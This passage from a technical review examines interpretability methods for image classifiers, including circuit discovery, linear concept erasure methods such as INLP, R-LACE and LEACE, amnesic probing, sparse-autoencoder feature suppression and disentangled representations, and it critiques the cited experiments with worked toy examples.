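Żukowska and colleagues applied Vi-CD to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and to the image encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They measured faithfulness as accuracy on the target class when only the circuit kept its original values. In the ImageNet model, circuits with under 10% of the connections (about 200) had nearly perfect accuracy.

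The researchers compared these circuits with ones from faster methods. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, which is faster than measuring it directly, as activation patching does (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*). Choosing connections by attribution patching worked little better than choosing them at random. A refined version, which combines gradients from several points between the corrupted and original states, did better but needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD for similar accuracy.

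The thresholds came from a search for settings that kept over 80% of the performance, so the high accuracy is partly a result of how they were chosen. The small number of connections that sufficed is more informative.

Żukowska and colleagues argue that selecting connections is better than selecting components, because a component may send information to several places for different purposes. If a head sends information about stripes to one MLP and about grass to another, a search over connections can keep the stripes and drop the grass, while a search over components has to keep or drop both. The argument is good, but their measurements don't test it, because all the methods they compared, including the random one, select connections.

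The faithfulness score also doesn't measure whether a circuit is specific to its class, because every test picture shows that class. A "zebra" circuit that raised the zebra score for any striped or horse-like animal would still pass. To check this, the researchers merged the circuits for two classes and found that the merged circuit could distinguish between them without further training. But the ten ImageNet classes they used, such as church and golf ball, are easier to tell apart than a zebra and a horse.

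### The corrupted picture determines what the circuit is for

Vi-CD can find a connection only if the connection's value differs between the original and corrupted pictures. If the two values are the same, swapping them changes nothing, so the search drops the connection however much the classifier depends on it.

The invented cow scores from the beginning show what this means for causal factors. The intact network gave the cow on pasture a score of 9.0. Depending on the corrupted picture, a circuit has to restore a different part of this score:

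| Corrupted picture | Its cow score | Points to restore | What the circuit must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pasture | 4.0 | 5.0 | Information about the cow |
| Cow on beach | 6.1 | 2.9 | Information about the grass |
| Empty beach | 1.0 | 8.0 | Both |

Vi-CD's class circuits use the kind of corruption in the first row. The classifier in this example gets nearly 3 points from the grass, but the grass is present in both versions, so its contribution reaches the output without being part of the circuit. The circuit would therefore seem to show that the network recognises cows from the cow itself. Żukowska and colleagues excluded the background intentionally, and they say their procedure steers the search towards the object and away from spurious correlations. This is reasonable for studying how the network processes the object, but such a circuit can't be evidence that the network doesn't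 use a shortcut.

It also limits what "sufficient" means here. The circuit is enough to restore the decision in a network that still receives the original background, but may not be when the background comes from another picture.

The researchers used a different corruption to study typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture changes the model's answer. They treated the picture with the word as the original and the picture without it as the corrupted version, so that the search would pick out connections that carry the text's effect. They then partly blocked the parts of the model that send signals along these connections by subtracting the pattern of activity that the text adds. With large text, the share of pictures labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%.

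The researchers set the strength of the intervention to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the small loss of accuracy is a more important result than the size of that reduction. When they intervened on the same number of connections outside the circuit, attacks became less successful only once the model's general performance was deteriorating badly. This supports the claim that the circuit matters when the rest of the model is working, which a keep-only test alone can't show.

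Even without corrupted pictures, the choice of images affects which circuit a search finds. Hamblin and colleagues studied an AlexNet unit that responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders. Searching with terrier pictures gave a circuit that kept the unit's response to terriers but, when heavily pruned, largely lost its response to metal. Searching with metal pictures gave the reverse. The two circuits shared much of the first layer and then diverged. As a control, they mixed the pictures and split them at random into two halves. Both halves gave nearly the same circuit, so the earlier difference came from the content of the pictures.

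### Two circuits that pass the same test

In the toy network, units A and B both detect grass, and either one is enough to keep the score at 1. The corrupted picture has no grass, so both units output 0 on it. A search that tests A first can replace A's value with 0 without changing the score, because B is still active. Replacing B's value as well then lowers the score to 0, so the search keeps B. A search that tests B first keeps A instead.

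| Tested first | Circuit found | Score with only the circuit | Score with only the circuit blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 |

Both circuits pass the keep-only test perfectly, yet they have no unit in common. Each leaves out a unit that is just as active in the intact network as the one it includes. The last column would alert an experimenter to the problem, since blocking the supposed circuit has no effect. (A backup component that becomes active only when others are blocked could also pass the keep-only test, and there are formal results on when explanations are not unique.)

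Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time. They measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Circuits for the same class had a similarity of between 0.6 and 0.8. If both circuits had 200 connections, a similarity of 0.6 would mean that they shared 150 and that each had 50 of its own. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class, and connections from attention heads varied the most.

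The shared connections seem to reflect the class. Circuits for two breeds of corgi resembled each other much more than either resembled the circuit for a revolver. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to redundancy in the model, and suggest that the search produces a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one.

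Redundancy probably explains only part of the variation. The circuits became steadily more alike as the researchers increased the sample from 8 pictures to 128, so some of the variation came from using too few. A connection whose effect is close to the threshold may also pass in one run and fail in the next, even if nothing else in the network duplicates it.

To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could take two circuits for the same class and measure the interaction between the group of connections unique to one and the group unique to the other. If the two groups duplicate each other, the interaction should be strongly positive and well above that of matched random groups. If they are borderline connections, it should be close to zero.

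## Can a concept be blocked instead of a component?

A circuit consists of components and connections, so a circuit search can separate two cues only if different parts carry them. Blocking the AlexNet unit that responds to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders, for example, would affect both. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A concept can also be spread across many units, in which case blocking any one of them removes only a small part of it.

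In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) summarises one explanation, called superposition. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction (a weighted combination of units) instead of its own unit. If so, an experimenter trying to block a concept should block its direction.

### Blocking a direction

Suppose a layer has two units, and a picture with an amount $g$ of grass and an amount $c$ of cow produces the outputs

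$$h = g\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + c\,(0.8,\ -0.6).$$

Both units respond to both concepts, but the directions are perpendicular, so the later layers can still separate the concepts. These layers compute the amount of grass by multiplying the units' outputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and adding the results. For the amount of cow, they use 0.8 and −0.6.

To block directions, the experimenter multiplies the activations by a projection matrix,

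$$P = I - W^\top W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the rows of $W$ are the directions to remove, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. For the single direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

A picture with 5 of each concept produces the outputs (7, 1). Blocking either unit changes both readings, while the projection removes the grass and leaves the cow as it was:

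| Blocked | Unit outputs | Grass reading | Cow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Unit 2 | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Grass direction | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

The projection sets the second unit to −3. In a network like VGG, which sets negative values to zero, no image could produce that value. The residual stream of a vision transformer can take negative values, so it suits the method better.

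The clean result also depends on the two directions being perpendicular. If a third concept, such as sky, had the direction (1, 0), the same projection would turn it into (0.64, −0.48), and its reading would fall from 1 to 0.64. If a layer represents more concepts than it has units, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so removing one concept will usually remove part of some others.

### Finding the direction

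In a real network, the experimenter has to find the direction from pictures with and without the concept. One way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and remove the direction it uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that one round of this is often not enough. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats it:

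1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of activations for which its weighted sum is zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

A small example shows why one round of projection can fail. Let $g$ be 1 for pictures with grass and −1 for equally many without it. Let $b$ be a picture's brightness, which averages zero and is unrelated to grass. One unit outputs $g + b$ and another outputs $b$. A probe can recover $g$ exactly by subtracting the second output from the first. Projecting out this direction leaves both units at $g/2 + b$, which is still higher on average when there is grass, so a new probe can detect grass better than chance. A second round removes that direction too, but it leaves both units at zero for every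 picture, so the brightness information is also lost.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the best projection of a fixed size. They set up a game between a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, which tries to predict the concept $y_n$ from the projected activations, and a projection $P$, which tries to make it fail. Leaving out the function that turns the classifier's score into a prediction, the game is

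$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $P$ may remove only $k$ directions. This is hard to solve because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE, their practical method, therefore also allows weighted averages of projections while it searches. It alternates between adjusting the classifier to lower the loss and adjusting $P$ to raise it, and after each change it moves $P$ back to the nearest allowed matrix. (Researchers have also used R-LACE inside an autoencoder during training.)

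R-LACE needed to remove only one direction in all the classification experiments. One experiment used BERT, a language model, to turn short biographies into vectors. A probe could predict the person's gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE removed one direction, a new probe's accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions for a similar effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%.

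The team also applied R-LACE to the pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. Removing one direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from recognising glasses, smiles or hats. Erasing the glasses concept added something like sunglasses to every face instead of taking the glasses off, so the pixels no longer showed who had originally worn glasses. Erasing a concept therefore removes information about whether it is present, but doesn't necessarily produce a picture without it.

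### The equal-means theorem

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that equal mean activations across classes are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The result holds for all convex losses, including cross-entropy.

Equal means are enough because the loss is convex. This makes any linear classifier's average loss on a class at least the loss at its average output for that class. Since the classifier is linear, that average output is its output at the class's mean activation. If all classes have the same mean activation, this output is the same for every class, so a classifier that always gave it would do at least as well.

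Equal means are also required. Start from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. For two classes with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, where a share $p$ of the pictures belongs to the second, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$-p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If the means differ, a small step in the direction of their difference lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats the constant guess.

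The theorem explains what INLP did in the brightness example. The mean activations with and without grass differ only in the first unit, but the probe also used the second unit to cancel out the brightness. Removing the probe's direction therefore left a difference between the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the difference between the means in a single projection. This method removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relationships between other words less.

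LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - d\ \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The fraction estimates how much of $d$ the current activation contains, taking correlations between units into account, and LEACE subtracts that amount. It needs no iterative training, only averages and covariances.

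Here is what each method leaves in the brightness example:

| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $g + b$ | $b$ |
| INLP, one round | $g/2 + b$ | $g/2 + b$ |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 0 | $b$ |
| LEACE | $b$ | $b$ |

R-LACE has to remove everything along the first unit's axis, including the brightness. LEACE uses the second unit to calculate how much of the first unit's output comes from grass, and subtracts only that.

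### What nonlinear classifiers can recover

Activations can still carry information about a concept when their means with and without it are equal. Suppose an activation is always 0 for pictures without grass, and either +1 or −1, equally often, for pictures with it. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns a weight of zero. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, the probe gives both answers a probability of 50%. But the square of the activation is 0 without grass and 1 with it, so a classifier that can compute a square is always right.

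The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In this example, answering "grass" whenever the activation is above 0.5 is right for 75% of pictures, even though the rule is linear apart from the cutoff. Training with cross-entropy wouldn't find this rule.

In practice, nonlinear classifiers can still recover a lot of information about a concept after INLP or R-LACE. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. After R-LACE was applied to the same kind of vectors, two types of nonlinear classifier recognised gender with over 90% accuracy.

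The effect of removing only linear information about a concept depends on where the experimenter removes it. The last layer of most image classifiers is linear, so erasing grass just before it makes each class's average score the same for pictures with and without grass. After an erasure at an earlier layer, later layers can recover information about grass with nonlinear operations. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, each time to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. Concept scrubbing still removes only linear information at each layer.

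Some methods try to remove nonlinear information as well. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probe with a neural network. If $f(x)$ is this network's score for the concept, with 0 meaning undecided, each step moves an activation to

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

which is where the score would be 0 if $f$ were a straight line near $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ can point a different way for each picture, so the method doesn't have to delete the same direction from all of them. It is still aimed at the probe that was trained, and another classifier may find something else.

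*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extends the game behind R-LACE using kernels, which let a linear method work with nonlinear functions of the activations. According to Belrose and colleagues, erasers fitted with one kernel don't work well against other kernels. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier, without destroying much other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

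### Encoded or used?

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether the network uses this information by erasing it and then measuring the network's performance on its own task.

They used INLP to erase grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, then measured how often the model predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it was right about 94% of the time. INLP can remove hundreds of directions, which might do harm whatever they contain, so as a control they removed the same number of random directions:

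| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify both part of speech and phrase starts with accuracy well above chance. Erasing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions, while erasing phrase starts did none. Without the random control, grammatical relations would look like by far the most important property. But erasing them removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was nearly as harmful.

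Elazar and colleagues ran another control to check whether INLP had removed more than the property. They gave the correct value of the property back to the model and retrained its final stage. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

In the tests above, the model could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly in its normal task.

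The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment at each layer of BERT. With 18 parts of speech, the differences between the class means span at most 17 dimensions, and LEACE removed 17. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still hadn't fully erased the concept. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. An experimenter who used only INLP would have attributed the model's reliance on part of speech to the wrong layers.

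Removing random directions is a weak control for this kind of damage, even when the number of directions removed is the same. A random direction is unlikely to carry much of any particular feature, while the directions that a probe finds may carry other features that the network needs.

### Deleting a correlated feature

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the concept has its own reliable unit. Training often produces a classifier with a large margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest example. Suppose a "grass" unit outputs 1 on hard pictures with grass and 3 on easy ones, while a "cow" unit outputs 1 on the hard pictures and −1 on the easy ones. For pictures without grass, all the signs are reversed. The grass unit alone classifies every picture correctly with a margin of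 1. A probe that weights both units equally also classifies every picture correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so training tends to produce it instead. Projecting out that probe's direction also removes part of the cow unit's output.

To test the consequences, Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers on examples in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't learn to use it. Erasing the concept should not have affected their accuracy. But when the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for INLP, accuracy fell, and on one set of artificial sentences it eventually reached 50%, no better than guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

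Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. At one level of correlation, the erasure made the classifier depend on a concept it hadn't used before. By the time accuracy started to fall, changing that concept in a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25%.

LEACE doesn't use a probe, but it can have the same effect. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show a cow, and there is grass in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. One unit outputs 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for grass. To erase grass, LEACE sets the grass unit to 0.5 on every picture. It also has to change the cow unit, whose mean would otherwise be higher for pictures with grass:

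| Picture | Share of pictures | Cow unit before | Cow unit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 40% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cow elsewhere | 10% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Grass, no cow | 10% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0.3 |

After the erasure, the cow unit averages 0.5 both with and without grass, as the theorem requires. The score of a classifier that uses only this unit did not depend on grass before the erasure, but now it does. Among pictures of cows, the presence of grass can now be determined exactly from the unit's value.

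He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If a concept and a label each have two values and are correlated, and the concept's classes have equal means overall, then any linear information about the label comes with linear information about the concept among pictures that share a label. Complete erasure, which also removes nonlinear information, has a corresponding problem. Using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, they confirm that information about the concept remains in practice.

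Another experiment used chest X-rays, where the label was a pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse) and the concept was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately within each label. In the cow example, it would leave the cow unit unchanged, because grass makes no difference to that unit among pictures that share a label. It would set the grass unit to 0.8 on every picture with a cow and to 0.2 on every other picture. Either unit would still help predict whether there is grass, but no better than the label does. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers of the diagnosis had lost under LEACE.

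This seems the better kind of erasure for a blocking experiment when the cue and the label are correlated, as a shortcut and its label always are in the training data. An experimenter can also run the sanity check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to apply the eraser to a classifier known not to use the concept and see whether anything changes.

### Directions found without labels

All these methods need pictures labelled for the concept, so they can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without such labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation $x$ as a combination of a few features from a long list:

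$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. Training minimises the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ plus a penalty on the average size of the entries of $z$, which encourages most of them to be zero. To block a feature, the experimenter sets its entry to zero, computes $\hat{x}$ and passes it to the rest of the network. (Some researchers suppress features in this way to correct a shortcut.)

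Sharma tried this on a convolutional network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last convolutional stage produces 768 numbers at each of 49 positions, and the autoencoder rewrote each set of 768 in terms of 8,192 features. Sharma selected eight features that seemed to correspond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and cabin windows. None responded only to its own part. For example, a feature for the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 sometimes responded to the engine area.

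For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most, then either suppressed the feature inside the network or blurred the picture. The table shows the average fall in the score of the correct class. The controls used a random feature or a random part of the same picture:

| Intervention | Fall in score | Fall with random control | Predicted label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
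| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the matching patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3-by-3 block of patches around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

Suppressing a feature across the whole image had much less effect than blurring one patch, and about 46 times less than blurring the block around it. This is likely because many other features also contribute to the score, and blurring a region can disrupt all of them, while suppressing one feature leaves the rest intact. Compensation by later layers probably doesn't explain the difference, because after this stage the network only averages the 49 positions and computes the class scores. The averaging also helps explain why suppressing a feature at a single position did almost nothing.

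The random features are not a strong control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given picture, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would suppress another feature that was equally active on the same picture. Without it, the results show that these eight features contribute a little to the correct score, but not that they contribute more than other active features do.

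Sharma suggests suppressing groups of related features. A concept such as landing gear might be spread over several of the 8,192.

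## Can blocking during training separate causal factors?

It is hard to block one concept cleanly when a network represents it together with others. Erasing the network's representation of grass can disturb a unit that detects cows, and a sparse autoencoder may split one concept among many features. Some researchers have therefore tried to control how a network organizes information during training. If each causal factor had its own part of the network, such as one group of units for the animal's shape and another for the background, an experimenter could block one factor without affecting the rest. Researchers call this arrangement a disentangled representation.

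### Independent causal mechanisms

The hope for such compartments rests on an assumption about how pictures arise. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, describe it as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The process that generates the data consists of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. If $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the variables in this process, their joint probability is

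$$p(x_1, \dots, x_d) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} p(x_j \mid \mathrm{pa}_j),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_j$ stands for the direct causes of $x_j$. Each term describes one mechanism, and changing one mechanism leaves the other terms as they were.

The principle concerns the mechanisms, so the factors themselves can still be correlated, as cows and grass are. Moving the cows to a beach would remove this correlation, but it would not change how a cow's shape produces an outline in a photograph.

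Parascandolo and colleagues tested whether networks could discover separate mechanisms without labels identifying them. They altered each handwritten digit in one of ten ways: shifting it in one of eight directions, inverting its contrast or adding noise. Ten small networks, called experts, then tried to restore each digit. Another network scored the results by how much they resembled unaltered digits, and only the expert with the best score learned from that example.

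In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one change. In the other three, one expert undid two changes and another undid none. A standard digit classifier was right on about 40% of the altered pictures, but after the experts restored them, it did almost as well as on the originals (about 99%). A single network with about twice as many weights as all ten experts together learned to undo only the contrast inversion.

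The experts had to start as near-copies of each other that left pictures almost unchanged. When they started from random weights, only one run in ten gave arguably good results, because one expert often outperformed the others on many kinds of picture early on and they couldn't catch up. The task was also easier than separating the factors of a photograph, because each training picture had undergone only one change, whereas shape, colour and background affect every photograph at once.

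### Pictures from separate modules

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, applied the principle to factors that act together. Their network generates pictures using one module for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. A fixed rule combines the results:

$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b.$$

Here $m$ is a mask that is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $f$ is the texture, $b$ is the background, and $\odot$ multiplies the values pixel by pixel.

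During training, all three modules receive the same class label and together learn to reproduce pictures from BigGAN, an existing image generator. Afterwards, each module can receive a different label, which gives combinations such as an ostrich's shape with a strawberry's texture. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, there are a billion possible label combinations.

Dividing the generator into three modules isn't enough to separate the factors, because one module could generate the whole image. Sauer and Geiger therefore added a training objective for each module. For example, the background module is trained to produce images in which a pretrained detector finds no prominent object. When they left out the texture or background objective, the images scored much better on a standard measure of image quality (198 and 196, compared with 130 for the full method), but the modules no longer separated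 their factors, so good image quality is not evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Classifiers trained on the pictures

To train a classifier to rely on shape, Sauer and Geiger gave the shape, texture and background modules each a random label and had the classifier predict the shape module's label. Texture and background then carry no information about the correct label. This blocks two cues in the training images but no part of the classifier itself.

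They tested the method on three versions of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. In coloured MNIST, the digit's colour predicts its label during training. The double-coloured version also has a predictive background colour, and Wildlife MNIST uses textures for the digit and background instead of colours. In the test pictures, only the digit's shape predicts the label. Guessing would be right 10% of the time:

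| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated pictures | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Learning-not-to-learn | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, five environments | not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original and recombined pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Adding ordinary generated pictures barely helped, so the gain came from recombining the factors and not just from having more pictures. The two rival methods use less information than Sauer and Geiger's, which is designed around the fact that each picture has a shape, a texture and a background, and includes a rule for combining them. Learning-not-to-learn discourages features that reveal a known unwanted cue, here the colour. Invariant risk minimisation looks for cues that predict the label equally well in several sets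 of training data, called environments.

On ImageNet, the separation was only partial. Sauer and Geiger trained a classifier with a shared body and three output heads, one for each factor, on equal numbers of real and recombined pictures, then tested it on pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another. The shape head followed the shape 55% of the time, compared with 21% for an ordinary classifier. It still often followed texture, perhaps partly because texture predicts the label in the real training pictures. Averaging the three heads gave 74.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary classifier.

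One test of dependence on the background compared accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects placed on random backgrounds. The gap between the two fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 1.2 points, from 78.9% to 80.1%, while accuracy on matching backgrounds fell by 2.8 points. The classifier relied less on the background, but most of the reduction in the gap came from lower accuracy when the background was useful.

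### An autoencoder with a divided code

In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms by Obstructing Classifiers*, Anand and Xu tried to make different parts of a network represent different causal factors by blocking information inside it during training. Their network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (the code) and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. They used digits coloured red, green or blue, and wanted one half of the code to represent the digit and the other half to represent the colour.

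The manuscript is undated but cites work from 2022. A CV that Anand appears to have written in late 2023 links to it as a "whitepaper" and dates the project to 2019 and 2020, but the manuscript must be later because R-LACE did not exist then. Anand's 2025 CV does not include the manuscript in its list of publications, and there is no sign of a peer-reviewed version.

The training works as follows:

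1. The encoder turns a picture into $2n$ numbers, and the method splits them into two halves of $n$.
2. A projection removes one direction from the first half to hide the colour, and another removes one direction from the second half to hide the digit.
3. The decoder rebuilds the picture from what is left, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error.
4. After some rounds of this, R-LACE, the erasure method based on a game between a probe and a projection, chooses new directions to remove from the updated codes. The cycle then repeats.

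The decoder needs information about both the digit and its colour. If it can't get the colour from the first half of the code, the encoder should learn to put the colour in the second half. The "classifiers" that the method obstructs are linear probes used to predict a factor from half of the code. The experiment doesn't include an image classifier, so it tests whether blocking can organise a representation and provides no direct evidence about how a digit classifier would make its decisions.

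Anand and Xu describe the approach as entirely new, but Fumero, Cosmo and colleagues had already proposed separating factors by projection in *Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (2021). Their method, however, learns from pairs of images that share a factor instead of from labels for each factor.

### How separate are the halves?

After training, Anand and Xu fitted new linear probes to each half of the code, with the projections still in place. The table shows how often the probes were right:

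| Numbers per half | Digit half: digit | Digit half: colour | Colour half: digit | Colour half: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Guessing | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

With five numbers per half, each half is better for predicting its intended factor but also contains information about the other. A probe on the digit half identifies the colour 48% of the time, well above the 33% from guessing. A probe on the colour half identifies the digit 39% of the time, almost four times the rate from guessing. Anand and Xu acknowledge that both figures are significantly above chance but still conclude that the halves "exclusively encode" one factor each, although their table supports only partial separation.

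Anand's project page for the method, *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms*, describes the accuracies of 0.39 and 0.48 as near-random. It also proposes a score for each half: the accuracy for the intended factor minus the accuracy for the unwanted one, divided by the accuracy for the intended factor. The digit half scores (0.74 − 0.48) / 0.74 = 0.35, and the colour half scores 0.61. The page gives 1.0 as the score for perfect separation, but a digit half that identified every digit and contained no information about colour would score only 0.67, because a random guess of the colour is right a third of the time. The score would be easier to interpret if it first subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing.

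The digit information also seems to be spread over both halves. With three numbers per half, a probe on the whole code identifies the digit 89% of the time, but probes on the separate halves are right only 42% and 32% of the time. If the probe on the whole code also received the projected numbers, it must have combined information from both halves.

Anand and Xu report that the divided autoencoder reconstructs images as well as an ordinary one. The ordinary autoencoder used a four-number code and had an error of 0.009. The divided one had the same error with three numbers per half, which leaves four dimensions after each of the two projections removes one. With five numbers per half, its error was lower, at 0.006, but that comparison isn't fair because eight dimensions remain.

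The experiment lacks a control that would show what the repeated blocking contributed. One could train an ordinary autoencoder with a ten-number code, split the code in half, and apply R-LACE to each half once at the end. If the probes gave similar results, the final projections would explain the low accuracies for the unwanted factors, and the blocking during training would have done little. If the autoencoder trained with blocking did better, its encoder must have learned to rearrange its information.

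### Why one direction isn't enough

Anand and Xu note that removing a single direction no longer hides the other factor completely when the halves are larger. They don't connect this to the number of classes, but the equal-means theorem behind LEACE may explain it. A factor is hidden from linear probes only when all its classes have the same mean. The means of three colours can differ along two dimensions, and those of ten digits along nine, so removing one direction may leave most of the differences in place.

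Suppose the mean codes for the colours form a triangle, with red at (2, 0), green at (−1, 1.7) and blue at (−1, −1.7). Removing the vertical direction leaves red at 2 and both other colours at −1. If the codes vary little around these means, a probe can still identify red but can't distinguish green from blue, so it is right for every red picture and half of the others, an accuracy of 67%. Removing the horizontal direction is even less effective, because all three colours remain distinct.

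An encoder could avoid this by placing the three means on a line, which would let R-LACE remove all the differences between them at once. But the training doesn't encourage this, because the code on the project page trains the encoder only to reduce the error in the rebuilt picture. R-LACE chooses its directions separately, and the encoder isn't penalised when the probes succeed in finding colour in the digit half. That colour may even help the decoder.

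The pattern in the table fits this explanation. With two numbers per half, only one dimension remains after the projection, and probes for the unwanted factor do no better than guessing. They do better with two remaining dimensions, and better still with four. To test the explanation directly, an experimenter could remove two directions from the digit half and up to nine from the colour half. The colour half would need more than nine numbers to be sure of having dimensions left for the colour. If the probes still did much better than guessing, something else would have to be the cause, such as R-LACE failing to find good directions.

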